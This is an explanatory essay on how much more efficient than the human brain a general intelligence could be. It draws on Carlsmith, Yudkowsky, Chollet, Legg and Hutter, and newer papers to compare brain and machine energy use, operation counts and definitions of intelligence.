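# How much more efficient than the human brain general intelligence could be, and why estimates of the gain are unreliable

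## What is being compared, and what a human brain uses

General intelligence is the capacity to learn and carry out a wide range of mental tasks, rather than one fixed task such as playing chess. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which shows that 20 watts is enough for general intelligence at the human level. A different design with the same abilities might need much less, so 20 watts may be far above the minimum.

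Two published estimates of how close the brain comes to the thermodynamic limit on efficiency differ by a factor of about 400,000. Yudkowsky (2021), in an imagined dialogue called *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, put the brain at about half a million times less efficient than the limit for its temperature. A 2026 modelling paper, *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, put the brain's energy use at only 1.26 times a limit of the same kind, which would leave almost nothing to gain.

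Much of the interest comes from forecasting. Carlsmith wrote *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know when AI systems would be able to do what people do, and a colleague used his figures to estimate when training such systems would become feasible. The brain's efficiency also affects what could happen once machines match people. If the brain is far from the most efficient possible design, those machines could still become much cheaper to run, or much more capable on the same hardware.

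### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The brain does most of its signalling through neurons, cells specialised to send and receive electrical and chemical signals. A typical neuron has a cell body, a set of branching fibres (dendrites) that mostly receive signals, and one long fibre, the axon, that carries signals away. The end of an axon meets another neuron at a synapse, a junction with a very thin gap. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down the axon. At the synapse, the spike can trigger a release of chemicals that cross the gap and raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. The size of this change is called the synaptic weight. It changes with experience, and those changes are a large part of learning. Memory and processing therefore share the same parts, as Riaz points out in *Could brain-inspired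 computers run on the same amount of power*. An ordinary chip keeps them apart and spends energy moving data between them.

The usual count of 86 billion neurons is based on the brains of four men aged between 50 and 71. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, worked back from the published average and range to the individual counts, which run from 78.8 to 95.4 billion. The standard method for small samples then gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion for the average among men. A later count of five elderly women's brains, by Roberto Lent's group, gives an interval of 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has a good explanation for the gap between the two studies. Lent (2025) replied to the criticism in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, rejecting the conclusion that the number is unknown and defending the figure and the counting method. The dispute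 is minor for comparing brains with machines, since the lowest and highest ends of these intervals, 61 and 99 billion, differ by a factor of 1.6.

Synapses are harder to count because they measure a few hundred nanometres across, so only electron microscopes can resolve them, and they start to decay soon after death. Most of the estimates that Carlsmith collected fall between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses per neuron, or 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion (10^14 to 10^15) in the whole brain. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski 2024), a survey of published counts, cites a total of about 1.5 × 10^14 for the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, but also a sample of cortical tissue that averaged nearly 30,000 synapses per neuron. The number of synapses is therefore uncertain by a factor of ten, apart from any uncertainty about what each synapse does.

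The whole brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* puts its volume at 1,200 cubic centimetres, and *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* puts it at 1,350. Spikes travel slowly compared with electronic signals, at very roughly 1 to 100 metres per second, and are fastest in thick, well-insulated axons.

### Power and firing rates

The figure of 20 watts comes from the brain's glucose consumption. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, used a median of 77 milligrams a minute for young adults. A gram of glucose releases about 15.6 kilojoules, so this is 1,200 joules a minute, or 20 watts. Oxygen consumption gives a slightly lower estimate. The 49 millilitres a minute in *Synapses*, a paper on the brain's energy demands, corresponds to 16 or 17 watts. Figures elsewhere run from 12 watts, in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*,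 to 25 watts, the top of the range in *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*. This twofold spread hardly matters to an argument about factors of thousands.

How much of the 20 watts to count matters more. In *The metabolic costs of cognition* (2025), Jamadar, Behler and colleagues found that effortful, goal-directed thinking raises the brain's energy use only about 5 percent above rest, or by about one watt. The modelling paper that puts the brain close to its physical limit counts only the 3 watts or so used for computing and communication. Estimates of the share that goes to signalling also disagree. Jamadar and colleagues report 70 percent for the brain's grey matter, while Lennie assigned about 13 percent of the neocortex's energy to spikes and their effects. Depending on what is counted, the figure for the brain is 1, 3 or 20 watts. One watt is surely too low, because a resting brain still regulates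 the body, and researchers interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* say it is also busy with memory and prediction. Twenty watts is the safest figure for what a working brain needs, and most comparisons use it.

Energy also limits how often neurons can fire. Lennie estimated that one spike in a human cortical neuron uses 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells. The neocortex uses about 3.4 × 10^21 of these molecules a minute. Half of them power the pumps that move ions across cell membranes. The pumps use most of their share to hold cells at their resting voltage, which leaves 3.9 × 10^20 molecules a minute for spikes. Across 19 billion cortical neurons, that is enough for an average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or about one spike every six seconds. When Lennie changed several assumptions at once to lower the energy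 used per spike, the average rose only to 0.94 spikes per second.

Other published averages are higher. Quanta Magazine gives 4 spikes a second, and the experts Carlsmith consulted tended to use 1 to 10. Lennie's energy budget rules out an average of 4 across the neocortex, because even 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Carlsmith settled on 0.1 to 1, partly because electrodes may favour the busiest cells, which would inflate averages based on recordings. The energy budget looks like the better evidence, but it covers only the neocortex, and most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum.

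Using neurons' maximum firing rate instead of their average can inflate an estimate of the brain's activity a hundredfold. Yudkowsky gives about 200 spikes a second as the maximum for a typical neuron. Carlsmith cites recordings from slices of human cortex in which one fast-firing type of neuron reached 338, and Quanta Magazine puts the theoretical maximum at 500.

### The improvement factor

For any one resource, the improvement factor is the amount a brain uses divided by the least that any system of equal competence would need:

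$$I = \frac{R_{\text{brain}}}{R_{\text{min}}}$$

If the resource is power and the factor is 1,000, some possible system could do everything a human brain does on 20 milliwatts. The factor need not be similar for volume, training time or computation, so the claim that intelligence could be "a million times more efficient" has no definite meaning until we know which resource it refers to.

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in the format that computers use for scientific work. FLOP/s means FLOPs per second. Neurons do not perform FLOPs, so for a brain even the top of the fraction is an estimate. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software, and he took figures from 10^13 to 10^17 seriously.

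People who argue about the improvement factor are often arguing about different questions, either whether it exceeds one or how large it is. It cannot be less than one, since the brain is itself a system of the required competence, and it equals one only if no possible system can manage with less. A person can be sure that the factor exceeds one without knowing its size. Yudkowsky, for example, is confident that a mind could match a human's on fewer operations per second, but he writes that "we know almost nothing" about how much computing power general intelligence takes at any given level of understanding. To fix the size, somebody would have to find the minimum. A lower bound, meaning a proof that no method can do the job with less than a stated amount of computation, would limit how large the factor could be, while a working system that used less than the brain would show that the factor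 is at least a certain size. Carlsmith's methods supply neither, as he says, because they are evidence that certain amounts of computation are enough, and the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way.

The mind that needs the least computation might be a program that no engineer would think of and no training process would find. Carlsmith distinguishes the FLOP/s that a task requires from the FLOP/s required by a system that people could actually find. The second figure can only be the same or larger.

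### The claim and the counterclaim

The claim is that the brain is far from the most efficient possible general intelligence. Yudkowsky makes a strong version of it. He says that someone who really understood the subject could build a mind at least as powerful as a human one with fewer floating-point operations per second than the brain usefully performs. He adds that the brain's "software" will not turn out to be even 1 percent as efficient as the theoretical maximum. Taken literally, that puts the improvement factor for computation above 100.

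Others think the brain is already near the limit, at least in places. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* concludes that evolution has brought the brain's energy efficiency almost as far as it can go. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, expected that for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and take up most of its resources. A more modest objection is that we can't tell how far the brain is from the limit. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge with only one older bridge to look at. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but without a theory of bridge-building, it is unclear how many fewer would do. We lack such a theory for brains too, and Wang (2026) writes in *How does the brain do more with less energy?* that it "remains unclear why the brain works so efficiently".

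### Running a mind, training one, and building one soon

Training a system to be competent can take vastly more resources than running it once it is finished. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing 4.9 million games against itself.

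The 20 watts is the power needed to run a person's brain. Training that brain takes all the years between birth and adult competence. Two decades at a steady 20 watts come to about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, though the real draw changes with age. A newborn's brain uses about 120 kilocalories a day, or under 6 watts, according to *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*, and in early childhood the brain can take up to half of the body's resting energy. In computational terms, thirty years is close to a billion seconds, so a brain that did the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s would perform about 10^24 FLOP by maturity. This total is usually called lifetime-learning compute. A machine could be more efficient than the brain to run but much less efficient to train, or the reverse, so the improvement factor for running a mind doesn't determine the factor for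 training it.

A gain can be possible in principle but still a long way off. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, from 2023, calls a superintelligent machine impossible to build with present-day semiconductors because of the energy it would need, but does not call it impossible in principle. Carlsmith made a similar distinction between having enough computing power and matching human abilities. When he wrote, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 could perform around 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could perform around 4 × 10^17. By his estimates, hardware with enough raw arithmetic to match a brain already existed. He did not conclude that machines would match people soon, because a computer also needs enough memory and fast enough access to it, and someone has to create the software.

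## What it means for one mind to be more efficient than another

Efficiency is the amount of work a system does per unit of some resource:

$$\eta = \frac{\text{work done}}{\text{resource used}}$$

If two systems do the same work and one uses a tenth of the energy, it is ten times as energy-efficient. The improvement factor compares a brain with the most efficient possible system in this way, so it is undefined until both the work and the resource are specified. Depending on those choices, the same brain and chip can be anywhere from roughly equal in efficiency to 16 orders of magnitude apart.

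### Choosing the task, the resource and the boundary

A description of the work a system does has to cover how many kinds of task it can do and how well it does them. A pocket calculator multiplies using almost no energy, but it can do little else, so we can't learn anything about general intelligence from its efficiency. François Chollet, who designed a series of puzzle tests for AI, set out conditions for a fair comparison in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Both systems should be able to learn the same range of tasks, and they should be compared at a level of skill that both can reach. They should also start with similar built-in knowledge, because a designer can reach any level of performance on a known task by building the answers in.

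Efficiency can be measured against energy or several other resources. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, a blog post about a contest to test Jacob Cannell's claims about the brain, quotes a summary of the essay that started the argument. The essay separates energy efficiency (operations per joule) from spatial efficiency (operations per cubic millimetre) and speed (the delay in performing a learned task). It also treats the number of steps in a basic computation and of examples needed for learning as resources. An engineer can often save one resource by using more of another, so a system that is much more energy-efficient may also be slower or larger.

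The accounting boundary is the choice of which energy uses to count. A brain uses 20 watts, but *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) counts the whole body's 100 watts towards human learning, because the whole body may help to gather the information. For machines, *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) estimates that a typical data centre uses 1.2 to 1.5 times as much electricity as its computers alone, mostly because of cooling and power conversion. These choices change a result by a factor of five at most. Including the energy used for training can change it far more, and some writers even count evolution as part of the brain's training.

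### Multiplying two numbers

Max H, a commenter on the contest post, took the comparison between brains and computers literally. A person who has to multiply two decimals would probably need several minutes, which Max H put at less than 0.008 FLOP/s. That is at most one product every 125 seconds. On 20 watts, each product costs at least

$$\frac{20\ \text{W}}{0.008\ \text{FLOP/s}} = 2{,}500\ \text{joules per FLOP}$$

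A current AI chip uses about 10^-13 joules per operation, which makes it about 16 orders of magnitude more efficient. The exact gap depends on the machine and its numerical precision. In the table below, the operations per joule are Sharma's figures, and the other columns are calculated from them.

| Hardware and number format | Operations per joule | Joules per operation | Person's energy divided by hardware's |
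|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan supercomputer, 64-bit | 5.9 × 10^10 | 1.7 × 10^-11 | 1.5 × 10^14 |
| Nvidia B200 chip, 16-bit | 4 × 10^12 | 2.5 × 10^-13 | 10^16 |
| Nvidia B200 chip, 8-bit | 2 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^-14 | 5 × 10^16 |
| Nvidia B200 chip, 4-bit | 4 × 10^13 | 2.5 × 10^-14 | 10^17 |

The El Capitan figure comes from a benchmark run on the whole machine, while the B200 figures are the manufacturer's peak ratings. For real AI workloads, Sharma assumes only 10^12 operations per joule, since moving data and cooling the equipment also take energy. The 4-bit row also overstates the chip's advantage, because a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values and many adults can multiply numbers that small from memory in about a second, using 20 joules. If the person and the chip both work at 4-bit precision, the gap shrinks from 10^17 to about 10^15.

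The result also depends on which energy is counted for the human. Counting only the extra watt that hard thinking takes gives 125 joules per product instead of 2,500. None of these adjustments comes close to closing the gap, but the gap is in arithmetic, a task for which the brain has to use billions of neurons in a very roundabout way.

### Counting synaptic operations

The chip's lead disappears if the unit of work is one step inside the machine. For a brain, the usual choice is the synaptic operation, which is what one synapse does when a signal reaches it. Olin-Ammentorp assumed 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and an average of 0.7 spikes per second. With the lower number of synapses, the calculation is

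$$\frac{10^{14} \times 0.7\ \text{per second}}{20\ \text{W}} = 3.5 \times 10^{12}\ \text{synaptic operations per joule}$$

and the higher number gives ten times as much. The brain therefore manages 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. A chip that spends 10^-13 joules on an operation manages 10 trillion, which is inside that range. Most of the 170 AI chips and systems in a survey that Olin-Ammentorp used fall below even the lower figure, though some that work with 4-bit and 8-bit numbers approach or pass it.

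Sharma also assumes that the brain runs on 20 watts, but he gets a different efficiency. He credits the brain with 10^15 to 10^17 operations per second, because some of the estimates he draws on also count processing in the dendrites and slower chemical signals. This gives 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 operations per joule, and he concludes that the brain is still roughly 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude more efficient than AI hardware in sustained use. The two results differ almost entirely because they count different things as operations.

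Max H objects to this kind of comparison because FLOP/s measures a system's outward performance and synaptic operations per second does not. A machine rated at a million FLOP/s can take in a million pairs of numbers each second and return a million results. Enough synapses in the right arrangement produce human-level thought, but an outsider can't infer from the rate of synaptic operations alone what the system can do. Max H adds that this would be true even if every synaptic operation were necessary and used as little energy as possible.

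The objection seems right, and it applies to chips as well. When a chip runs a language model, an AI system that produces text, the user wants the text, and the multiplications are internal steps like the brain's synaptic operations. Near-equality per operation means that the two kinds of hardware use similar amounts of energy on their smallest steps. To compare how efficiently they think, we would also need to know how many steps each takes to do the same piece of thinking.

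An alternative is to compare the energy that people and machines use on tasks both can do. Max H thought the two were fairly close on image recognition and board games, though the result depended on the difficulty of the task and how it was measured. Max H saw no rigorous way to compare them on tasks that no machine could yet do, such as solving a new olympiad-level mathematics problem. That example is now out of date. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) cites hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an AI system generated in a single batch, many of them with computer-checked proofs. Anyone with a record of the electricity used could now compare it with the energy a mathematician's brain uses.

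### Energy per word

Olin-Ammentorp compared people and machines on a task they share, producing language. People converse at about 200 words a minute. A 20-watt brain uses 1,200 joules in a minute, so each word takes about 6 joules, or 4 to 12 across the usual range of speaking rates. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and Olin-Ammentorp counted each word as two tokens. In public measurements of 12 models on Nvidia data-centre chips, the models used clearly less energy per word than a person.

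The 6 joules include the energy for everything else the brain does during a conversation, such as seeing and regulating the body. Olin-Ammentorp argues that this energy should be counted because a person can't switch those processes off. Counting the whole body's 100 watts instead would give 30 joules per spoken word.

On the machine side, the low figures depend on serving many users together, which engineers call batching. A chip spends a lot of energy fetching the model's parameters from memory, and one fetch can serve a whole batch of requests. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token for a batch of size *b* as

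$$E(b) \approx \frac{mb + k}{b} = m + \frac{k}{b}$$

where *m* is the energy that each request needs for itself and *k* is the energy that the batch shares. A lone user has to bear all of *k*. The comparison therefore favours a busy data centre, and a robot that runs its own model for one owner would do worse. Larger batches also make each user wait longer for the next token. A brain serves one person at a time with little delay, and by Olin-Ammentorp's estimate its synapses hold 200 to 2,000 times as much information as the largest memory among the 170 AI systems.

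The quality of the words is harder to hold constant. Someone who spends an eight-hour day writing 1,000 words of careful prose uses about 580 joules of brain energy per word, nearly a hundred times as much as in conversation. Many current models also generate long stretches of reasoning before a short answer, which raises the energy they use per useful word. Olin-Ammentorp acknowledges as another weakness that the method treats language as a necessary basis for effective thought. The result is good evidence that machines can produce ordinary text on less energy than a speaker uses, if the energy used for training isn't counted, but it doesn't extend to everything else a brain can do.

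### Bits per joule

Counting words doesn't work for comparing a robot with a rat. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes two more general measures, one for learning and one for control, both in bits per joule. Each uses mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

Their measure of learning is thermodynamic epiplexity per joule. Epiplexity here means the amount of an environment's structure that an agent has stored in its internal state:

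$$\eta_{\mathcal{E}} = \frac{I(W_{\text{after}}; Z \mid W_{\text{before}})}{E}$$

*Z* stands for the hidden facts about the environment, *W* for the agent's internal state before and after learning, and *E* for the energy used inside the boundary. Conditioning on the earlier state means only new knowledge counts. If a robot works out which of eight equally likely layouts its maze has, it learns 3 bits, because three yes-or-no answers pick out one of eight. If that takes 6 joules, it learns half a bit per joule.

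Control has its own measure, empowerment per joule. Empowerment is the amount of influence that an agent's actions can have on what it later observes:

$$\eta_{\mathcal{C}} = \max_{p(A)} \frac{I(A; O)}{\text{expected energy cost of } A}$$

*A* is a sequence of actions, *O* is what the agent's sensors register after the last action, and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions. A robot that can reliably move to any of eight distinguishable places has 3 bits of empowerment, and one whose actions change nothing has none. So a fixed camera could score well on learning and zero on control.

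Takahashi and Hayashi also proved that a carelessly drawn boundary can make the apparent efficiency of learning unlimited. Suppose the facts to be learned are a string of *n* random bits, and a blank memory of *n* zeros enters the boundary without counting against the machine's efficiency. The machine goes through the string and flips a memory bit wherever the matching fact is a 1. The memory now holds an exact copy of the string, so the machine has learned *n* bits. Repeating the same steps would restore the zeros, so the process erases nothing. In principle, a machine can carry out such reversible steps with arbitrarily little heat if it works slowly enough. If it releases ε joules of heat, it has learned *n*/ε bits per joule, which grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

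The missing energy was used outside the boundary, to prepare the blank memory. Erasing a used memory releases a minimum amount of heat per bit, called the Landauer limit. Counting this energy restores a ceiling of about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule at room temperature. Takahashi and Hayashi also recommend reporting bits per second, because a process that releases almost no heat can be extremely slow.

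Real machines are so far from this limit that the energy needed to wipe memory hardly affects their efficiency. But it is easy to make the same mistake with inputs that take more energy. A company that downloads a language model and counts only the electricity for running it omits the energy used to train it, much as the proof omits the energy needed to wipe memory.

Takahashi and Hayashi call their numbers "benchmark-relative rather than universal" because someone has to decide what the hidden facts *Z* are. The choice is obvious for a maze with eight layouts, but a city or a conversation may have no single correct list of things to know, and a longer list allows an agent to learn more bits. The result also depends on how finely the sensors distinguish outcomes, how long the test lasts, and whether the agent's idle power counts. The measures can be used to compare two systems under the same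 choices, but they are of little use for comparing figures from different tests.

The paper's worked example shows how much the choices matter. It compares two Pythia language models, one with 410 million parameters and one with a billion, trained on the same text. On a standard test, the smaller model needs 3.44 bits to encode each token and the larger one needs 2.98. Over a billion tokens, the larger model saves about 4.5 × 10^8 bits. Training it took an estimated 4.4 × 10^9 joules more, so it saved about 0.1 bits per extra joule. But that figure depends on the choice of a billion tokens. With ten billion tokens of similar text, it would be about 1 bit per joule, because the saving grows with the length of the test and the training energy stays the same. The paper opens by calling the brain orders of magnitude more efficient than AI, but it calculates neither measure for a brain.

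### Whether intelligence itself includes efficiency

So far, competence and resources have been separate quantities. Researchers who define intelligence disagree about whether they should be. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, keep resources out entirely. Their score for an agent π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here μ is an environment that a computer program could simulate, and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in it. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments carry more weight. An agent scores highly by doing well across a very wide range of environments, so Deep Blue, the IBM computer built for chess, would score very low.

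Legg and Hutter call adding resource limits to the definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every agent already faces them and the definition need not mention them. If some new kind of computing removed them, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not think it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. They still consider efficiency important and name intelligence per unit of computation as a key goal for AI research.

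By this definition, the most intelligent possible agent is a theoretical one called AIXI. Genewein and colleagues explain that its method of prediction makes the fewest errors on average over all computable environments, so no agent learns more from the same data. But no computer can run AIXI, and brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady gains in intelligence. The mind that uses one resource most efficiently, such as data, can therefore be extremely inefficient with another, such as computation.

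Chollet builds efficiency into the definition. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and sums up each task's contribution as

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are the relevant information that the system starts with, and experience is the new relevant information it receives in training. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the final test departs from what practice prepared the system for. A system that knew the answers in advance would show high skill but little intelligence. Chollet doesn't present his definition as the only true one. A similarly titled dialogue, *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), accepts that quick learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that.

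The resource in Chollet's formula is information. He mentions energy, computation, time and risk only as alternatives that other researchers might add. Under his definition, as under Legg and Hutter's, the rat would therefore be as intelligent as a person if it learned as much from the same start and the same experience, whatever the size of its brain. An improvement factor for energy or computation makes sense under either definition.

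An improvement factor for training data is harder to define. If two systems start with the same knowledge and one learns the same skills from a thousandth of the experience, that system is more intelligent by Chollet's formula, so the two no longer have equal competence. Legg and Hutter's score also rises when an agent learns faster. An improvement factor for training data therefore requires defining competence by the skills a system ends up with.

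Chollet's later work measures efficiency in moves, which are easier to count than information. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, describes a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people. Moves stand in for data, time, computation and risk together, but a machine's internal reasoning doesn't count as a move, so it can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that tests like this may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

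In March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1 percent on this test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. It scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only notes it had chosen to keep, and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

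The run with the higher score cost about $19,000. If only 1 percent of that paid for electricity, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the run used about 7 billion joules. A human player's brain uses about 24,000 joules in a 20-minute session, which is roughly the designers' time limit for one game. Seven billion joules would power a brain for nearly 300,000 such sessions, far more than the number of games in the test. Astra needed fewer moves than most people but almost certainly used far more energy.

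## How many operations a brain performs, and whether fewer would do

A count of the brain's operations can mean three different things. The simulation count is the number of operations a computer needs to imitate the brain's mechanisms at a chosen level of detail. A sufficient count is any number of operations with which a machine could match a brain's performance by some method. The minimum is the smallest sufficient count. The improvement factor for computation depends on the minimum.

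Carlsmith compares simulating a small circuit with reproducing only its output. The circuit, about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and their relatives, produces a rhythm that controls muscles. Biologists can reproduce the rhythm with the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the flow of ions through a neuron's membrane. This takes about 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, or 36 million for all 30. Storing the rhythm and replaying it, by updating 30 outputs a thousand times a second, would take 30,000 operations per second, which is 1,200 times fewer. But the replay would take fewer operations partly because it did less. Eve Marder, who studies the circuit, told Carlsmith that its mechanisms also keep the transitions between rhythms smooth, and that most models miss this.

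The computation needed to simulate a whole brain depends mostly on the level of detail. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave estimates ranging from 10^15 FLOP/s, for a model of whole populations of neurons, to 10^43, for one that follows single molecules. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on emulating brains, participants judged that the necessary level of detail would require between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. Carlsmith used four methods to estimate how much computation would be enough.

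### Counting spikes at synapses

He puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the signals that pass between cells. Whatever happens inside a cell, he reasons, can affect performance only by changing the signals that the cell sends. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike that arrives at a synapse, so the low and high totals are

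$$10^{14} \times 0.1 \times 1 = 10^{13}\ \text{FLOP/s} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10^{15} \times 1 \times 100 = 10^{17}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

One FLOP is enough if a spike only raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, because that is a single addition. The allowance of 100 covers the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 FLOP for tracking how a synapse's effect changes over 20 milliseconds. It also leaves room for learning, which Sarpeshkar put at 10 FLOP or more per spike and which, in the usual way of training artificial networks, only about doubles the computation per step.

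In *Brain Efficiency*, the essay that led to the prize contest, Jacob Cannell says he thinks Carlsmith's range is needlessly wide because it includes too many poorly informed estimates. Cannell counts about 2 × 10^14 synapses, each active about once every two seconds, and assumes 1 to 10 low-precision operations each time. That gives 10^14 to 10^15 operations a second, which is within Carlsmith's range. The two broadly agree on the most likely figures, but they disagree about how seriously to take the possibility that synapses do something much more complicated.

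Both calculations assume that a synapse needs computation only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps and one FLOP per synapse per step, the total rises to between 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s. If each synapse receives one spike a second, 999 of every 1,000 updates occur when no spike is arriving, and these are wasted unless something important changes at the synapse between spikes.

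### Modelling a single neuron

A simulation also has to compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith compared several models of a neuron and multiplied the amount of computation each requires by 10^11, roughly the number of neurons in the brain.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule from artificial networks, every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10^13 |
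| Izhikevich's simplified spiking model | 13,000 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model | 1.2 million | 10^17 |
| Seven-layer network that imitates a detailed model | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |
| Detailed model of a neuron with its dendrites | about 10^13 | about 10^24 (very rough) |

He thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is already more detailed than good performance requires, so his range stops there. In one review, simple models predicted 60 to 82 percent of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells, the main type of neuron in the cortex. But the experimenters had injected current straight into the cell body, which bypasses any computing that the dendrites do.

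Carlsmith considers the dendrites the largest uncertainty in this part of the estimate, because they can combine signals in ways that simple addition doesn't capture. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested why this might add little computation. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs, adding them takes 1,000 FLOP, and applying one nonlinear step, such as a threshold, takes perhaps 10 more. If instead ten branches each add 100 inputs and apply a nonlinear step, and the cell body then does the same with their results, the total rises from 1,010 FLOP to 1,120. The neuron now works as a small network but needs only 11 percent more computation. Because dendrites branch like a tree, they can't have more of these nonlinear steps than inputs.

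However, both models in this comparison process every input at every time step. If an estimate counts only the spikes that arrive, but the branches still need recalculating every millisecond, 100 or 1,000 branches per neuron could multiply the total by a similar factor.

David Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) found evidence for a much larger figure. They trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron and needed seven layers to match it to the millisecond. When they removed the effects of one type of receptor from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. Running one of these seven-layer networks for every neuron in the brain would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

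That result is weaker evidence than it looks. The team expected that a smaller network could do the job. Predicting a system may also take far more computation than the system usefully performs. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which might take a supercomputer to predict but can't do a supercomputer's other work. The team proposed a more direct test, teaching a living cortical neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. If a single neuron could learn that, the case for a high count would be much stronger.

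The same method can badly overestimate the computing power of a machine whose workings are known. The V100, a graphics processor, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per cycle, which comes to 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Counting small parts can therefore give a poor idea of the useful work they do together, though neurons aren't transistors, and a model of the brain could also give too low an estimate by leaving out something essential.

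### Scaling up from the retina

Another approach, Carlsmith's functional method, starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. The best-known example is by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who began with the retina, the thin layer of neural tissue at the back of the eye. He took its job to be detecting edges and motion. In his experience with robot vision, one such detection took about 100 calculations. The retina sends its results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, and people stop seeing separate images at about ten frames a second. The retina therefore needs

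$$10^6\ \text{fibres} \times 100\ \text{calculations} \times 10\ \text{per second} = 10^9\ \text{calculations per second}$$

Moravec then scaled this up by the size of the brain. A ratio of 100,000 gives 10^14 calculations a second, the total Carlsmith reports. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* puts the figure at 10^13, which corresponds to a ratio of 10,000. Moravec used his estimate to forecast human-level AI.

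The right ratio depends on which feature of the brain one scales by. The last column of the table uses later retina estimates of 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s.

| Scaled by | Brain divided by retina | Total from Moravec's 10^9 | Total from the later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^19 |
| Number of neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^18 |
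| Number of synapses | 100,000 to 1 million | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^20 |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 |

The later estimates come from two artificial neural networks that researchers trained to predict the spikes of the retina's output cells, one in salamanders and the other in primates. Carlsmith estimated that they use roughly 10^7 and 10^8 FLOP/s per cell, and multiplied by a million cells. The retina also does things Moravec didn't allow for, such as adapting to changes in lighting, anticipating motion and signaling when an expected flash fails to appear. Still, Carlsmith found it surprising that these extra tasks could multiply the computation by 10,000 or more. He suspects that part of the gap arises because Moravec counted the operations for a visual task, while the networks had to reproduce individual cells' spikes. Moravec's figure is therefore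 closer to the computation sufficient for an incomplete list of the retina's tasks, while the later estimates are closer to the computation used to simulate its cells.

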